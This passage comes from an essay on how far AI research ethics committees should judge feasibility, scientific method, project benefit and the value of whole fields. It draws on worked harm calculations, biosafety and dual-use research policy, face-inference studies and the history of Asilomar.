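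The 50-unit figure is a useful upper bound. No probability can exceed 1, so if the other two inputs are right, misuse of a working model can't cause more than 50 units of harm on average. When a project's upper bound is below 20, the committee can approve it without discussing feasibility. A high upper bound is also a good reason to ask for safeguards. Limiting the typing model to approved hospitals, with a 0.01 chance of misuse, would lower the upper bound to 10 units, so the project would pass however well the model worked.

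Assuming that a project will succeed makes the most sense when its team expects it to, or when nobody could undo the results. Once a team has published a model for anyone to download, it is too late for the committee to see how good the model is and reconsider.

A committee that treats the upper bound as its estimate will overstate a project's expected harm. Take a project with a 1% chance of working and the same figures for misuse and added harm. Its expected harm is half a unit, but the committee would score it at 50, a hundred times too high. A project with a 90% chance of working would score only slightly too high. The rule therefore most penalizes speculative work, which includes a lot of early university research.

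In one kind of decision, the chance of success really does drop out. Suppose a committee weighs a project's benefit against its harm, and both occur only if the project works. The net value is then:

P(project works) × (benefit if it works − harm if it works)

If the benefit is larger than the harm, the expected result is positive whether the probability of success is 0.01 or 0.9. A committee that compares the two can therefore ignore feasibility, as long as it assumes success on both sides. It still has to consider harm that occurs during the research, such as a leak of the volunteers' keystrokes. A committee that compares harm alone with a fixed limit can't ignore feasibility. Jordan's two exclusions therefore conflict, because the more strictly her committee keeps to harm, the more it needs to know about feasibility.

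In research on people, the usual compromise is to rely on another body's estimate. The international CIOMS guidelines, as quoted in *Knowledge, Awareness, and Attitudes about Research Ethics among Dental Faculty*, let an ethics committee choose whether to carry out a scientific review, arrange one, or verify that a competent body has found the research sound. For animal research in Canada, national policy makes the institution responsible for independent merit review before the animal committee gives final approval, according to Queen's University's *University Animal Care Committee (UACC)*.

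Merit reviewers don't usually estimate a project's chance of success, which the committee needs to estimate the risk of misuse. They decide whether a proposal deserves support, and they may give high marks to an ambitious project that will probably fail. The committee would have to ask them for a probability. It should also read the grant application to check that the team claims the same chance of success there as it does to the committee, since a team has an incentive to tell its funder that the model will work and to tell the committee that misuse is unlikely.

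Animal committees sometimes use a fourth method, the pilot study. The US Office of Laboratory Animal Welfare (OLAW) has advised that pilot studies can be an appropriate way to determine whether a larger study is technically feasible. A researcher can propose a pilot or the committee can require one, and the committee must approve it either way. The typing team could run a pilot with 50 volunteers, release nothing, and report the measured accuracy to the committee. A pilot is better than guessing, except where the pilot itself would produce the dangerous result.

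Jordan's own scheme also needs technical forecasts, because somebody has to judge whether countermeasures and kill switches will work before the committee can decide a project's risk group and level of review. She may have meant to exclude only the feasibility of a project's goals, but she doesn't make that distinction.

### Is bad science bad ethics?

Method is harder to exclude from review than feasibility, because many reviewers regard it as part of ethics. A study that can't answer its research question exposes its subjects to risk for no benefit. The Declaration of Helsinki, which Jordan quotes in her history of review, requires medical research on people to follow generally accepted scientific principles.

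UK policy in the 2000s tried to keep scientific review separate from ethical review. Official guidance told research ethics committees that additional scientific review was not their task, but also that they should be "adequately reassured" about a study's design. In *Never mind the scientific quality, feel the ethics?*, Angell, Bryman and colleagues examined how committees behaved under these rules by analysing 141 letters to applicants whose projects a committee had refused or sent back with questions.

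Committees raised scientific issues in 104 of the letters, most often about how the researchers would choose their sample.

| Outcome | Letters | Letters raising any scientific issue | Letters raising feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent back, later approved | 85 | 51 (60%) | 2 |
| Sent back, later refused | 26 | 24 (92%) | 3 |
| Refused at first review | 23 | 23 (100%) | 6 |
| Sent back, no final decision known | 7 | 6 (86%) | 1 |

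These figures overstate how often committees generally raised scientific issues, because Angell and colleagues deliberately included extra refusals and left out projects that committees approved at once. The difference between the rows is more informative. Committees raised feasibility for nine of the 49 projects they refused and only two of the 85 they sent back and later approved. Half of the feasibility letters were about recruitment, such as whether busy family doctors would find time to hand out information sheets. We can't tell from the letters whether feasibility caused the refusals, since a weak proposal usually has several faults.

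One letter shows a possible problem with leaving the science to earlier reviewers. The committee objected that a study had only 45% statistical power, meaning a 45% chance of detecting a real difference. The applicants reported that the study had already been through independent external, company and internal reviews. If the committee was right, three sets of reviewers had missed the problem or let it pass.

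Part of the difficulty was administrative, because applicants had to tell the committee what kind of scientific review their project had received but didn't necessarily have to attach the reviewers' reports. Angell and colleagues suggest sending committees all the reports, which would reduce duplication with little effort. They also suggest accepting that committees will judge science and giving them members who know the relevant methods.

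Dawson and Yentis (2007), in *Contesting the science/ethics distinction in the review of clinical research*, argue that the distinction between science and ethics is incoherent and that committees have an obligation to consider a study's science. *TGN1412 Remembered* reaches a similar conclusion from the 2006 Northwick Park trial, in which six healthy men suffered organ failure after receiving an experimental drug. It argues that UK committees have both an ethical responsibility and a legal duty to review the science, and that guidance to the contrary is mistaken.

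One of the letters in Angell and colleagues' sample supports this side well. A committee thought that a trial of a skin cream could not answer its question, so patients in the placebo group would go without a proven treatment for no clear purpose. In that case, the design flaw was what made the trial harmful to patients. But many other letters were about the wording of questionnaires or the size of samples, where competent scientists might disagree with the committee. Angell and colleagues are right to doubt that every such complaint is about harm.

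The bioethicist David Hunter offers a way to limit the committee's role while accepting that poor science makes a study ethically worse. He thinks a committee should reject research that is morally bad, but not research that is only morally poor. In his view, its job is to enforce satisfactory behaviour and encourage excellence.

This seems the best answer to Dawson and Yentis. They may be right that a committee has to consider the science, but that doesn't mean it should refuse a project over every weakness. If the typing team recruited too few older volunteers, for instance, the committee could advise it to find more. But if a clinic planned to use the model on older patients straight away, the same gap would lead to wrong diagnoses, and the committee could refuse the project until the team fixed the gap.

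US guidance on animal research is close to this position. In about 2009, OLAW assigned scientific merit to NIH's expert review groups and animal welfare to the local committees. It also expected the local committees to consider whether a procedure was relevant to health, knowledge or the good of society, because otherwise the study would waste animals. It concluded that "some overlap is inevitable". According to UC Merced's summary of the committees' duties, federal policy also has them evaluate whether the use of animals is "consistent with sound research design".

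Institutions differ on whether animal research committees should judge scientific merit. NIH's own committees do not, while UC Davis' *Animal Care and Use Protocol/Amendment Review and Renewal Process* (2022) includes a check that each project "has appropriate merit". Some evidence supports checking merit. According to *How animal ethics committees make decisions*, a review of studies from several countries, protocols with weaker safeguards against biased results tend to lead to publications with the same weakness. Reviewers could therefore catch some flaws before any animal suffers, but committee members seem less likely to discuss an experiment's validity than the choice of animal model.

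Bernstein and colleagues report that panel members at Stanford's Ethics and Society Review also discussed when a fault in method becomes an ethical fault. They cite sociology as a field that treats the two as connected, because incorrect methods undermine trust in the field and spread false conclusions that affect public policy. They don't report that the panel settled on a rule.

The panel still discussed method when it affected who might be hurt. Six faculty members had proposed AI tutors for use online and in schools. The panel noticed that a tutor trained to maximise long-term engagement could learn to concentrate on students who were likely to stay anyway and neglect those most likely to drop out, who are often poorer. When the panel asked how the team would prevent this, the team replied that finding out was one of the project's goals and promised to work with experts in educational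 equity. What a model optimises is a technical choice, but the panel had to discuss it to judge the harm to poorer students. Jordan's committee would probably have asked the same question and treated it as one about harm.

### Reading character from faces

Sometimes a method does harm because it doesn't measure what its makers think it measures. In *Automated Inference on Criminality Using Face Images* (2016), Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained models on 1,856 photographs of Chinese men, about two-fifths of whom they labelled criminals, and reported that the best model was right about 90% of the time. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Margaret Mitchell and Alexander Todorov replied in *Physiognomy's New Clothes* (2017) that the two groups of photographs came from different sources. In the published examples, only the non-criminals wore white-collared shirts, so the model could have scored well without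 learning anything about criminals' faces.

Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, then at Stanford, made a similar claim about sexual orientation in *Deep Neural Networks Are More Accurate Than Humans at Detecting Sexual Orientation From Facial Images* (2018). They used 35,326 pictures from a dating site. Given one picture of a gay man and one of a straight man, their model correctly identified which was which 81% of the time, compared with 61% for human judges. For women, the figures were 71% and 54%. Wang and Kosinski presented the result as a warning about privacy. Agüera y Arcas and his colleagues argued that the model could be relying on make-up, facial hair, glasses and camera angle rather than face shape.

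Stanford's IRB had approved the study. Its review covered the people in the pictures but not what a government that punishes homosexuality might later do with the method. The journal's reviewers then judged the paper as psychology. After protests, the journal re-examined the ethics approval and went ahead with publication. Neither the IRB nor the journal was responsible for asking what would happen to people if the claim was wrong and officials believed it.

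A somewhat better tool than the one in the paper might classify 81% of gay men and 81% of straight men correctly. If an official used it on 1,000 men, of whom 50 were gay, it would flag about 40 of the gay men and about 180 of the 950 straight men. More than four in five of the flagged men would be straight, and the official would put them in danger along with the flagged gay men.

The formula for misuse leaves this out, because it counts only harm from projects that work. A second term fixes that:

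expected harm = P(works) × harm if it works + P(fails) × harm if it fails

Both harms here are averages that already include the chance that someone uses the model. Suppose the typing model fails, but there is a 2% chance that employers buy it anyway because they believe the advertising, and 1,000 people then lose jobs over a disease that the model can't detect. The harm if it fails is 20 units, and the total is:

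0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 20 = 26 units

The project is now above the limit of 20, even with the low estimate of success. This also shows that assuming success gives a safe upper bound on harm only if a working tool would do at least as much harm as a broken one. If a committee assumed success for a model said to read criminality from faces, it would overlook the most likely problem, which is that the police would trust a tool that doesn't work.

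Merit reviewers can catch flawed work, but perhaps only after its makers have publicised it. In 2020 Harrisburg University announced software that could supposedly predict criminality from a face with 80% accuracy and no racial bias. More than 2,000 people signed an open letter against publishing the paper that described it. The publisher, Springer Nature, replied that its reviewers had already rejected the paper.

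The surgeon Paolo Macchiarini implanted artificial windpipes that he said would become living tissue, and most of the patients who received them died. *Philosophy of Science Can Prevent Manslaughter* recounts that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had turned down his papers because he offered no evidence of how the implants could become living tissue. The ethics council at his institution, the Karolinska Institute in Sweden, dismissed this lack of evidence as ethically irrelevant, although it was the fault that mattered most for patients' safety.

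A committee can guard against this without reviewing every method in full. It could ask whether anyone would suffer if the project's main claim were false and, if so, who has checked the claim. For a new way to compress video, the answer to the first question is probably no, and the committee could stop there. For a face-reading model, it would need an independent specialist to check where the photographs came from.

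### Risks that seem out of reach

A committee that does estimate feasibility can make the opposite mistake and dismiss a danger because AI doesn't yet have the capability. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), updated in November, cautions that biological designs from AI "may not be viable" and so may pose no risk, and that finding out requires making the physical DNA and testing it. Any one design may fail, but that would be a poor reason to approve a whole class of projects without scrutiny.

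Recent work on viruses shows how quickly a judgement about feasibility can go out of date. In November 2024, Evo's developers reported that the AI model, which was trained on DNA, could write sequences as long as a bacterium's genome, but these lacked many of the genes a complete genome needs. In September 2025, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues reported using Evo and its successor to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses.

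The two results aren't strictly comparable. The virus has only 11 genes, far fewer than a bacterium, and the team used a natural virus as its template. The virus was also harmless to people, and the developers had left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the models' original training data. Still, a reviewer who thought at the start of 2025 that AI had almost no chance of writing a working viral genome would have been proved wrong before a one-year grant ended.

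A committee should therefore date its estimate and consider how long the project will last. If better general-purpose models raised the typing project's chance of success from 20% to 50% during the study, the expected harm from misuse alone would rise from 10 units to 25. When it approves the project, the committee could require the team to return before release if its results, or a new model from another laboratory, raise the chance of success above 40%.

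## The benefit of a project and the value of a field

The benefit of the typing project is that, if its model works, some patients will start treatment years earlier. The value of the field concerns whether anyone should build software that detects illness from ordinary behaviour. Someone could welcome the earlier diagnoses and still wish the field didn't exist. Jordan excludes the value of the field from her committee's work but leaves the role of a single project's benefit unclear.

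People often confuse the benefit of a project with the value of its field. An applicant may justify a small study by pointing out how many people have nerve diseases, and an opponent may reject a harmless study because of other research in the field, but neither argument is about what the study itself would add.

### What one project adds

A committee can treat benefit the same way as marginal risk, by counting only what the project adds. Suppose a working typing model would bring earlier treatment to 500 patients, but a new blood test would reach 400 of them anyway. The project then adds earlier treatment for 100. For a fair comparison, an applicant who counts only the 1,000 job losses that employers couldn't otherwise have caused should also count only these 100 patients.

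Most review committees, including IRBs and animal committees, have to weigh a project's risks against its benefits. The biosafety committee, Jordan's main model, is a partial exception. She quotes a description of its work in which risk assessment is the "fundamental core". This emphasis on risk may be why benefit has such an uncertain place in her design.

A committee that gave benefit no weight would make odd decisions. Suppose it refuses any project that would cause more than 20 units of harm, and it reviews two projects that would each cause 25. One would speed up diagnosis for thousands of patients, and the other would let a phone keyboard guess its user's mood for advertisers. The committee would refuse both. If each would cause only 15 units, it would approve both.

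### Seven conditions for the riskiest biology

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) set out a more detailed way to weigh benefit against risk. It sorted risky work on biological agents into two categories. Category 1 covered experiments on listed agents and toxins, such as making a pathogen harder to detect. Before these could go ahead, the funding agency had to decide that the potential benefits justified the potential risks.

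Category 2 was for the highest risks. It mainly covered work that experts would expect to create, use or transfer a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, meaning one that experiments had made more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity. A panel in the government department reviewed each proposal, and its members could not report to the head of the office that might pay for the work. The proposal had to meet seven conditions:

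1. An independent merit review has found the work scientifically sound and worthwhile.
2. An assessment of the overall risks and benefits has concluded that the potential benefits to society justify the potential risks.
3. No feasible and equally effective method could answer the same question with less risk.
4. The lead researcher and the institution have shown that they can do the work safely and respond quickly to accidents and security breaches.
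5. Reviewers expect the researchers to communicate the results responsibly, so that society gets the benefit.
6. The form of funding lets the government or the institution manage the risks and oversee the work throughout.
7. The work is ethically justifiable.

The first condition let the panel rely on reviewers who had already judged the science. The third would be useful for AI, because many AI projects could answer the same question in several ways. The typing team, for example, might learn just as much from a model that never leaves a hospital's computers. But the third condition rules out a project only if a safer design is "equally effective". Suppose a safer design were 95% as accurate and cut the expected harm from 10 units to 1. The riskier design would still meet the third condition, because the safer one is slightly less accurate, and the panel would have to object under the second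 condition instead.

The seventh condition was the vaguest. The policy listed values for the panel to consider (non-maleficence, beneficence, justice, respect for persons, scientific freedom and responsible stewardship) but gave no weights. A member who thought that nobody should ever make a pathogen more transmissible could have voted against every proposal on this ground without reading the details. The other six conditions were about the individual proposal, not whether this kind of research was worth doing. The policy was based on the assumption that some of it was. Under the policy, local reviewers were expected to understand that placing a project in either category did "not necessarily mean the research should not be conducted".

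These conditions ended in July 2026, when the U.S. government replaced the policy with one that bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Researchers must still write a risk-benefit assessment for work that might fall under the ban, so this kind of weighing continues for individual projects.

### Why leave the field out?

One decent reason for a committee to ignore the value of a field is that nobody gave it the authority to judge this. If a university appoints seven people to check projects for harm, they have no more right than any other seven people to decide whether society should have emotion-recognition software. The best reply is that a university can still decide what it will host, just as a hospital can choose not to offer cosmetic surgery without banning it for everyone else. This reply works well if the university's governors make the decision, but less well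 if a committee they appointed for another purpose makes it for them.

The members also have no special knowledge of how a field will turn out. They can question a team about its data, but a field's effects depend on companies, laws and inventions that don't exist yet. Nobody else has this knowledge either, and the people who know a field best usually earn their living from it. Whether earlier diagnoses justify more surveillance is partly a question of values, on which experts have no special authority. Evans wants research governance to include people who have gained less from past research and often bear its burdens. That is a good reason to ask a wider group, but not to let a committee of mostly AI specialists decide.

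Researchers are likely to appeal to academic freedom. If committees could refuse a project because they disliked its subject, researchers would avoid unpopular subjects, including some that later turned out to be important. Donald Fredrickson, who directed NIH when it issued the first recombinant DNA guidelines, describes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) how deeply American biologists came to believe in the autonomy of science and its right to regulate itself. But the freedom to ask a question doesn't obviously include the freedom to release whatever answers it. In AI the two are hard to separate, because the result of a study is often a working model that anyone can copy. A committee could let the typing team study how disease changes typing but stop it from releasing the detector. The committee would only have to judge the harm from that project's output, so it still wouldn't need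 an opinion about the field.

Committees at different institutions would also reach different verdicts. Suppose 50 universities could host a line of research and each committee, deciding independently, has a 90% chance of refusing it. The chance that all 50 refuse is:

0.9^50 ≈ 0.005

So there is a 99.5% chance that at least one university allows the work, even though nearly every committee is likely to be against it. Defenders of a wider scope can reply that committees also disagree about harm, as Jordan says of IRBs, and nobody concludes that they should stop judging it. But a team refused because of harm can often add safeguards and apply again. If the committee rejects its whole subject, the team can only move to another university, and the refusal may then prevent very little.

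The last worry about letting a committee judge a field's value is that the committee could be captured. Jordan lists politicisation, stacked membership and capture by powerful interests among the known hazards of review boards. On a committee of seven, four determined members could close a field at their university for religious or commercial reasons, or out of a grudge against a rival department. The reply is that a narrow scope doesn't prevent capture. If most members work in AI, they may share an interest in never asking whether a kind of AI research should continue, and a rule against asking protects that interest. This kind of capture seems about as likely as a hostile takeover, and harder to notice.

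### One hundred small harms

The main objection to a narrow scope is that harm can add up without any committee seeing it. Suppose a committee approves every project with an expected harm below 5 units. Over several years it receives 100 projects, each of which would add 1 unit. All of them pass easily, and together they add:

100 × 1 = 100 units

Together, the 100 projects do 20 times the harm allowed for a single project, even though the committee has followed its rule correctly every time. A lower limit wouldn't help much. All 100 projects would still pass if the limit were 2 units, and if it were half a unit, the committee would refuse all of them, including the first, which would have done little harm on its own.

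Marginal-risk reasoning makes this worse, because each tool the committee approves adds to what people can already do, and the next tool is judged against that. The fiftieth team compares its tool with a world that already contains the first 49. If its tool overlaps with theirs, it may add only a tenth of a unit.

The problem is even worse when several teams are building the same thing. Suppose ten teams are about to finish practically identical tools. Releasing any one of them would cause 100 units of harm, and releasing the other nine would add none. Each team can truthfully say that refusing its project alone would prevent no harm. Each project therefore has a marginal risk of zero, so the committee approves all ten and the 100 units of harm follow. In the earlier example the marginal risks added up to the total, but here they add up to zero.

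The arithmetic is correct for a decision about one team, but the committee has ten decisions to make, and it could prevent all 100 units by refusing all ten projects. If the teams were at ten different universities, no single committee could do that. Before accepting a claim of low marginal risk, a committee should check whether the claim depends on other projects that the committee could also refuse.

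One remedy is a cumulative cap. The committee keeps a running total of the harm from each kind of project and stops approving projects of that kind when the total reaches a limit, say 20 units. Another is portfolio review, in which the committee considers all the proposals together and picks the best combination. To compare the two remedies, suppose that 20 of the 100 projects would each do 10 units of good and the other 80 would each do half a unit, where one unit of good offsets one unit of harm.

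| Rule | Projects approved | Good | Harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm below 5 units per project | 100 | 240 | 100 | 140 |
| Cap of 20 units, first come, first served | 20 | 48 (on average) | 20 | 28 |
| Good must exceed harm in each project | 20 | 200 | 20 | 180 |
| Portfolio review with a cap of 20 units | 20 | 200 | 20 | 180 |

The simple cap does worst, because it fills up with whichever projects arrive first, and most of those do little good. Portfolio review does much better, and so does a committee that considers each project separately and refuses any that would do more harm than good. So, in this example, weighing the benefit of single projects solves most of the problem without judging the field. The accumulation objection is strongest against a committee that looks only at harm, as Jordan says hers does.

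Weighing projects one at a time can miss two problems that a portfolio review could catch. If all 100 projects harmed the same few thousand people, a committee might reasonably refuse to let the total harm reach 100 units, even if every project did slightly more good than harm. Several teams might also promise the same benefit, so 20 claimed benefits of 10 units each would add up to much less than 200.

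Whoever runs the review would need to see enough projects. If 25 universities had four of the projects each, each local committee would see only four units of harm. Jordan's design includes a public registry of AI research projects, like those for clinical trials. She proposes it to increase public trust, but a federal committee could also use it to add up harm across institutions. The new US policy on biology has a definition of serious harm to society that combines an event's effects on different sectors, such as agriculture, energy and health care, but not the effects of many separate projects.

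A cap on cumulative harm may be harder to set than to enforce. Someone has to decide how much total harm from health-detection software is acceptable, which is difficult without some idea of what the software is worth. A committee applying the cap could still avoid ruling on whether the field should exist, but whoever set the cap would have come close to making that ruling.

### What Asilomar set aside

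The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 limited themselves mostly to hazards, although they knew of wider questions. In 1971 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, told a summer school in Sicily about his plan to put DNA from a monkey virus into bacteria. According to an account quoted in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025), a history for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary, about 80 people argued until midnight over whether anyone should do this kind of work, while Berg would have preferred to talk about health hazards. He gave up the experiment a few months later.

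Berg chaired the Asilomar organising committee and chose the final guest list. According to Fredrickson, about 90 guests were American, another 60 came from 12 other countries, and nobody attended as an organisation's representative. David Baltimore, another organiser, opened the meeting by saying that they would weigh risks against benefits but that the hazards were more important. He also ruled out any discussion of biological weapons, even though he thought recombinant DNA was possibly the most potent technology for making them. The participants also set aside gene therapy, inherited changes to human DNA and patents on living things. Philippe Kourilsky, a French biologist who was there, remembered the meeting as confusing because the participants discussed some fundamental issues only "in great disorder" and never faced others.

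The organisers had a reason for leaving out weapons. One of the meeting's working groups had written a statement calling for an international treaty against altering microbes for military purposes. When someone asked why it was missing from the final document, Baltimore said this was a conscious decision, because the participants had split over whether the issue was practical or a philosophical one about "rights of free inquiry". The meeting lasted only three and a half days, and Baltimore had warned at the start that if the people in the room couldn't agree, there was nobody else to turn to. They had a good chance of agreeing about containment, but probably very little of agreeing about the limits of science.

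They couldn't avoid those limits completely. In the final session, some participants kept trying to add that certain experiments were too dangerous to do under any circumstances. Berg and Baltimore resisted. Berg then offered a compromise stating that there was "a class of experiments that should not be done at all" with the containment available at the time, and it passed with few votes against. The compromise ruled out these experiments because of their hazards, without judging their worth, and they could be reconsidered if containment improved.

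According to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*, some later critics think the organisers kept the agenda narrow, pushing aside social and ethical questions, to make the technology look legitimate and persuade the public to leave its control to scientists. The guest list gives these critics some support, because Science for the People, a group that opposed genetic engineering, sent a document but had no one at the meeting. Sydney Brenner, one of the organisers, later said most people just read it and threw it away. One member of Science for the People thought sending a single left-wing critic to a conference of 150 people would have been a set-up.

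*Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* (2025), a history of the arguments in Germany and the United States, describes how the American public debate moved between about 1975 and 1977 from the moral limits of altering human beings to regulation and the danger of an accidental release. The critics would expect this shift, but it doesn't show that the organisers caused it. An epidemic from a laboratory is a frightening prospect, and newspapers might have concentrated on it whatever the agenda at Asilomar. The new debate was also about how much say the public should have in science, so the participants hadn't settled that question by leaving it out.

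Others thought that the scientists had been too cautious. James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, had joined the call for a pause in 1974 but later described it as "a silly emotional response", according to the magazine Distillations. Some activists and even a few scientists, by contrast, wanted to ban the research. More favourable verdicts tend to praise the method. InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering* quotes the view that Asilomar is "an exemplar of how scientists might debate risk", but notes that public interest groups took no part.

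A better defence is that governments were already dealing with weapons. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) discusses Asilomar, which scientists organised, alongside the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty between governments that came into effect on 26 March 1975, a month after the meeting. If the convention covered weapons made with recombinant DNA, the biologists could reasonably concentrate on laboratory safety.

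But Baltimore doesn't seem to have known how much the convention covered. Cobb reports that shortly after Asilomar, Baltimore suggested in passing that an international treaty would be a good idea, and that an official from the US arms control agency called to tell him the 1972 convention already applied to new biological weapons. The convention's members confirmed in 1980 that this included recombinant DNA. Even before Asilomar, the Soviet Union had begun a secret programme to make weapons with the technology.

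Cobb thinks the discussion needed Matthew Meselson, who wasn't at Asilomar. Meselson, a molecular biologist, had helped persuade President Nixon to abandon the US biological weapons programme and would certainly have known about the convention. It is hard to believe that a resolution by 150 biologists would have stopped a secret Soviet programme, but Meselson could have told those at Asilomar who was responsible for the question they were leaving out, and how weak the controls were.

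### Are there questions nobody should study?

The philosopher Philip Kitcher's *An Argument About Free Inquiry* (1997) makes one of the best-known arguments that researchers should leave some questions alone. Kitcher considers research into whether a disadvantaged group is naturally less able than others. He argues that people will treat the group worse if the results seem to show that it is, but that the group gains little if they show that it isn't, because prejudice hardly changes. People are also too quick to accept evidence that fits their prejudices, so even a weak study can do damage. Kitcher concludes that researchers have a duty not to pursue such questions.

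The argument also applies to an imaginary follow-up to the typing project, a study of whether people with early signs of nerve disease are worse at their jobs. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the results seem to show they are, which would cost these people 50 units, and a 70% chance that the results show they aren't, which would gain them 2 units. The expected effect is:

0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 50 = −13.6 units

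A supporter of free inquiry would question the figure of 2. John Stuart Mill argued that people need open discussion to discover when they are wrong, and employers may already believe that these applicants are worse workers. If a good study could change their minds, the gain might be 30 units, and the expected effect would then be positive:

0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 50 = 6 units

So the disagreement is largely about whether evidence against a prejudice weakens it. The answer probably differs between prejudices, so it is risky to apply Kitcher's conclusion to a whole field.

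Kitcher doesn't want the state to ban such research. A ban would let people who believe the prejudice say that officials are hiding the truth, and it might do more harm than the studies. He places the duty to avoid harmful questions on the researchers who choose what to study. A review committee is somewhere between the state and the researcher, and its refusal could look like official suppression to the team and its supporters. So even if Kitcher is right about which questions to avoid, he gives committees only a weak case for enforcing that duty.

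Some knowledge could be dangerous more directly, because it tells people how to do harm. Kaffee and colleagues discuss such "forbidden knowledge". They describe a framework for machine learning that would restrict access to research results by degrees. Its creators thought it infeasible to stop the field from developing in harmful directions, because most machine learning has countless uses.

*The Problems with Forbidding Science* (2009), by Gary Marchant and Lynda Pope, argues against banning research. As Kaffee and colleagues summarise it, the paper argues that countries can't enforce a ban internationally, lawmakers struggle to define a fast-moving subject, and nobody can predict which advances will have harmful uses. It adds that laws on science become outdated and that interest groups can misuse them.

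These objections are to laws, and not all apply equally to committees. A committee that meets every month can revise a bad rule much faster than a legislature. But it has even less power to stop the work elsewhere, and a small group may be able to control it more easily.

### The same dispute among AI researchers

Many AI researchers already think about whether they should do certain work at all. When Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in language technology in 2022, 59% agreed that it was unethical to build systems that people could easily misuse. In Kaffee and colleagues' survey, some respondents said they ask themselves "Should I build this?" Among those who took any precautions, 22.7% chose tasks that seemed hard to misuse, the most common precaution, but they didn't explain how they recognised such tasks.

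Katie Shilton, an information scientist at the University of Maryland, heard this kind of question often when she chaired the research ethics committee of a large association for human-computer interaction. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint* quotes her on how often people ask, especially about AI, "Should this kind of research even be a thing?" She divided the worries into four groups:

- tools that someone could turn against a population, such as facial recognition and location tracking
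- systems that may fix people in categories that don't suit them, such as Speech2Face, which guesses a person's face from a recording of their voice
- research on automated weapons
- tools for making false news, voices or images

In her view, it is much harder to say that a line of research shouldn't exist than to point out that someone is using a bad method.

Researchers can also build a judgement about a field into a definition. Kaffee and colleagues exclude software that predicts reoffending from their definition of dual use because they regard its *main* purpose as harmful. Some courts use such software because they believe it makes decisions fairer. A committee that adopted this definition would therefore be taking a position on a disputed field, perhaps without realising it.

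The dispute became very public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent AI researchers, signed it. Two others, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, opposed the pause and argued that governments should regulate products instead of research. The laboratories carried on. In 1974, Berg's group had made a narrower request, asking biologists to delay two types of experiment. One type gave bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to other DNA that could copy itself. Biologists largely complied, perhaps partly because they could still do most of their work.

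A review committee could face the same disagreement on a smaller scale. Suppose one member opposes the typing project because she thinks nobody should detect illness from ordinary behaviour. The chair could ask whether she would still object if the model never left the hospital, every patient had agreed to the test and no employer could get hold of it. If those safeguards would satisfy her, she objects to misuse, and the committee can make them conditions of approval. Otherwise she objects to the field itself, and no change to this project will resolve that.

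## Basic research and purely computational research

Basic research aims to understand something, with no particular use in mind. Under Jordan's statement of purpose, the committee would not oversee basic research that is "only provisionally related to AI in a hypothetical future". Every committee needs a rule like this, since almost any discovery might eventually contribute to some harm. The rule has to include a way to decide whether a project is close enough to a harmful use to be worth reviewing.

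The hardest cases at the moment are AI models for biology. A team can train one, use it to design a virus, and publish both the model and the design without handling a living organism. Biologists call work done entirely on computers *in silico* research, and US rules have mostly not restricted it.

### Close to what?

Jordan's test measures how close a project is to AI, not how close it is to harm. A biologist's study of how flies learn to avoid a smell might one day inspire a learning algorithm, but it is only provisionally related to AI, so the committee would ignore it. Proving a theorem about neural networks is already AI research, and Jordan's statement of purpose expressly covers neural networks, so the committee would apparently have to review the theorem even if nobody could think of a way to misuse it. She doesn't say what evidence would show that a project is only provisionally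 related to AI. In practice the researchers would decide, because a team that considers itself exempt wouldn't apply for review.

The definition of DURC is about harm, and it has two parts. Reviewers consider whether they can reasonably anticipate that the research will produce certain knowledge or products, and whether someone could then misapply them. The 2012 version said "directly misapplied". In its 2024 policy, the US Government changed this to misapplied "with no, or only minor, modification". The newer wording is easier to use, because a reviewer can list what a misuser would have to change. The drug-toxicity model would have met this part of the test easily, since its makers only had to reverse what it searched for. (The policy still wouldn't have covered it, because it was a tool for chemistry and the policy was about biological agents and toxins.)

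The 2024 policy also defined an outcome as "reasonably anticipated" if experts in the field would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood". They didn't need to be confident of it, but an outcome that was technically possible and highly unlikely didn't count. The definition set no numerical threshold. If one expert thinks 1% is non-trivial and another draws the line at 10%, they will disagree about a project with a 5% chance of producing the outcome, even if they agree about the science.

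A test of likelihood can also let the worst projects through. Suppose experts treat anything below 1% as highly unlikely. A project with a 0.5% chance of a result that would lead to a million deaths is then exempt, while one with a 20% chance of a result that would lead to 1,000 deaths needs review. The expected number of deaths is 5,000 for the exempt project and 200 for the other.

Under the 2024 policy, the lead researcher first compared the project with lists of agents and outcomes and told the funder about any match. After merit review, a committee at the institution checked the researcher's comparison and assessed the risk, and the funder verified the result. If the researcher found no match, though, the later checks might never start.

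In its July 2026 policy, the U.S. government dropped the question about misapplying knowledge. The ban on dangerous gain-of-function research covers work with a biological agent if the work has "a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent spread more easily, and the consequences could be serious. Work that only "could potentially result in" such an outcome goes to outside reviewers. The policy doesn't define "substantial risk". Researchers must attest in writing that they have checked their work against these criteria, and their institutions certify the answer. The outside reviewers may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year, so they may catch some mistaken ones.

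### Openness as a test

Export control uses a different test. In the 1980s the Reagan administration worried that the Soviet bloc was acquiring American technology for its armed forces. Even so, the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), known as National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), set a policy of leaving the products of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible.

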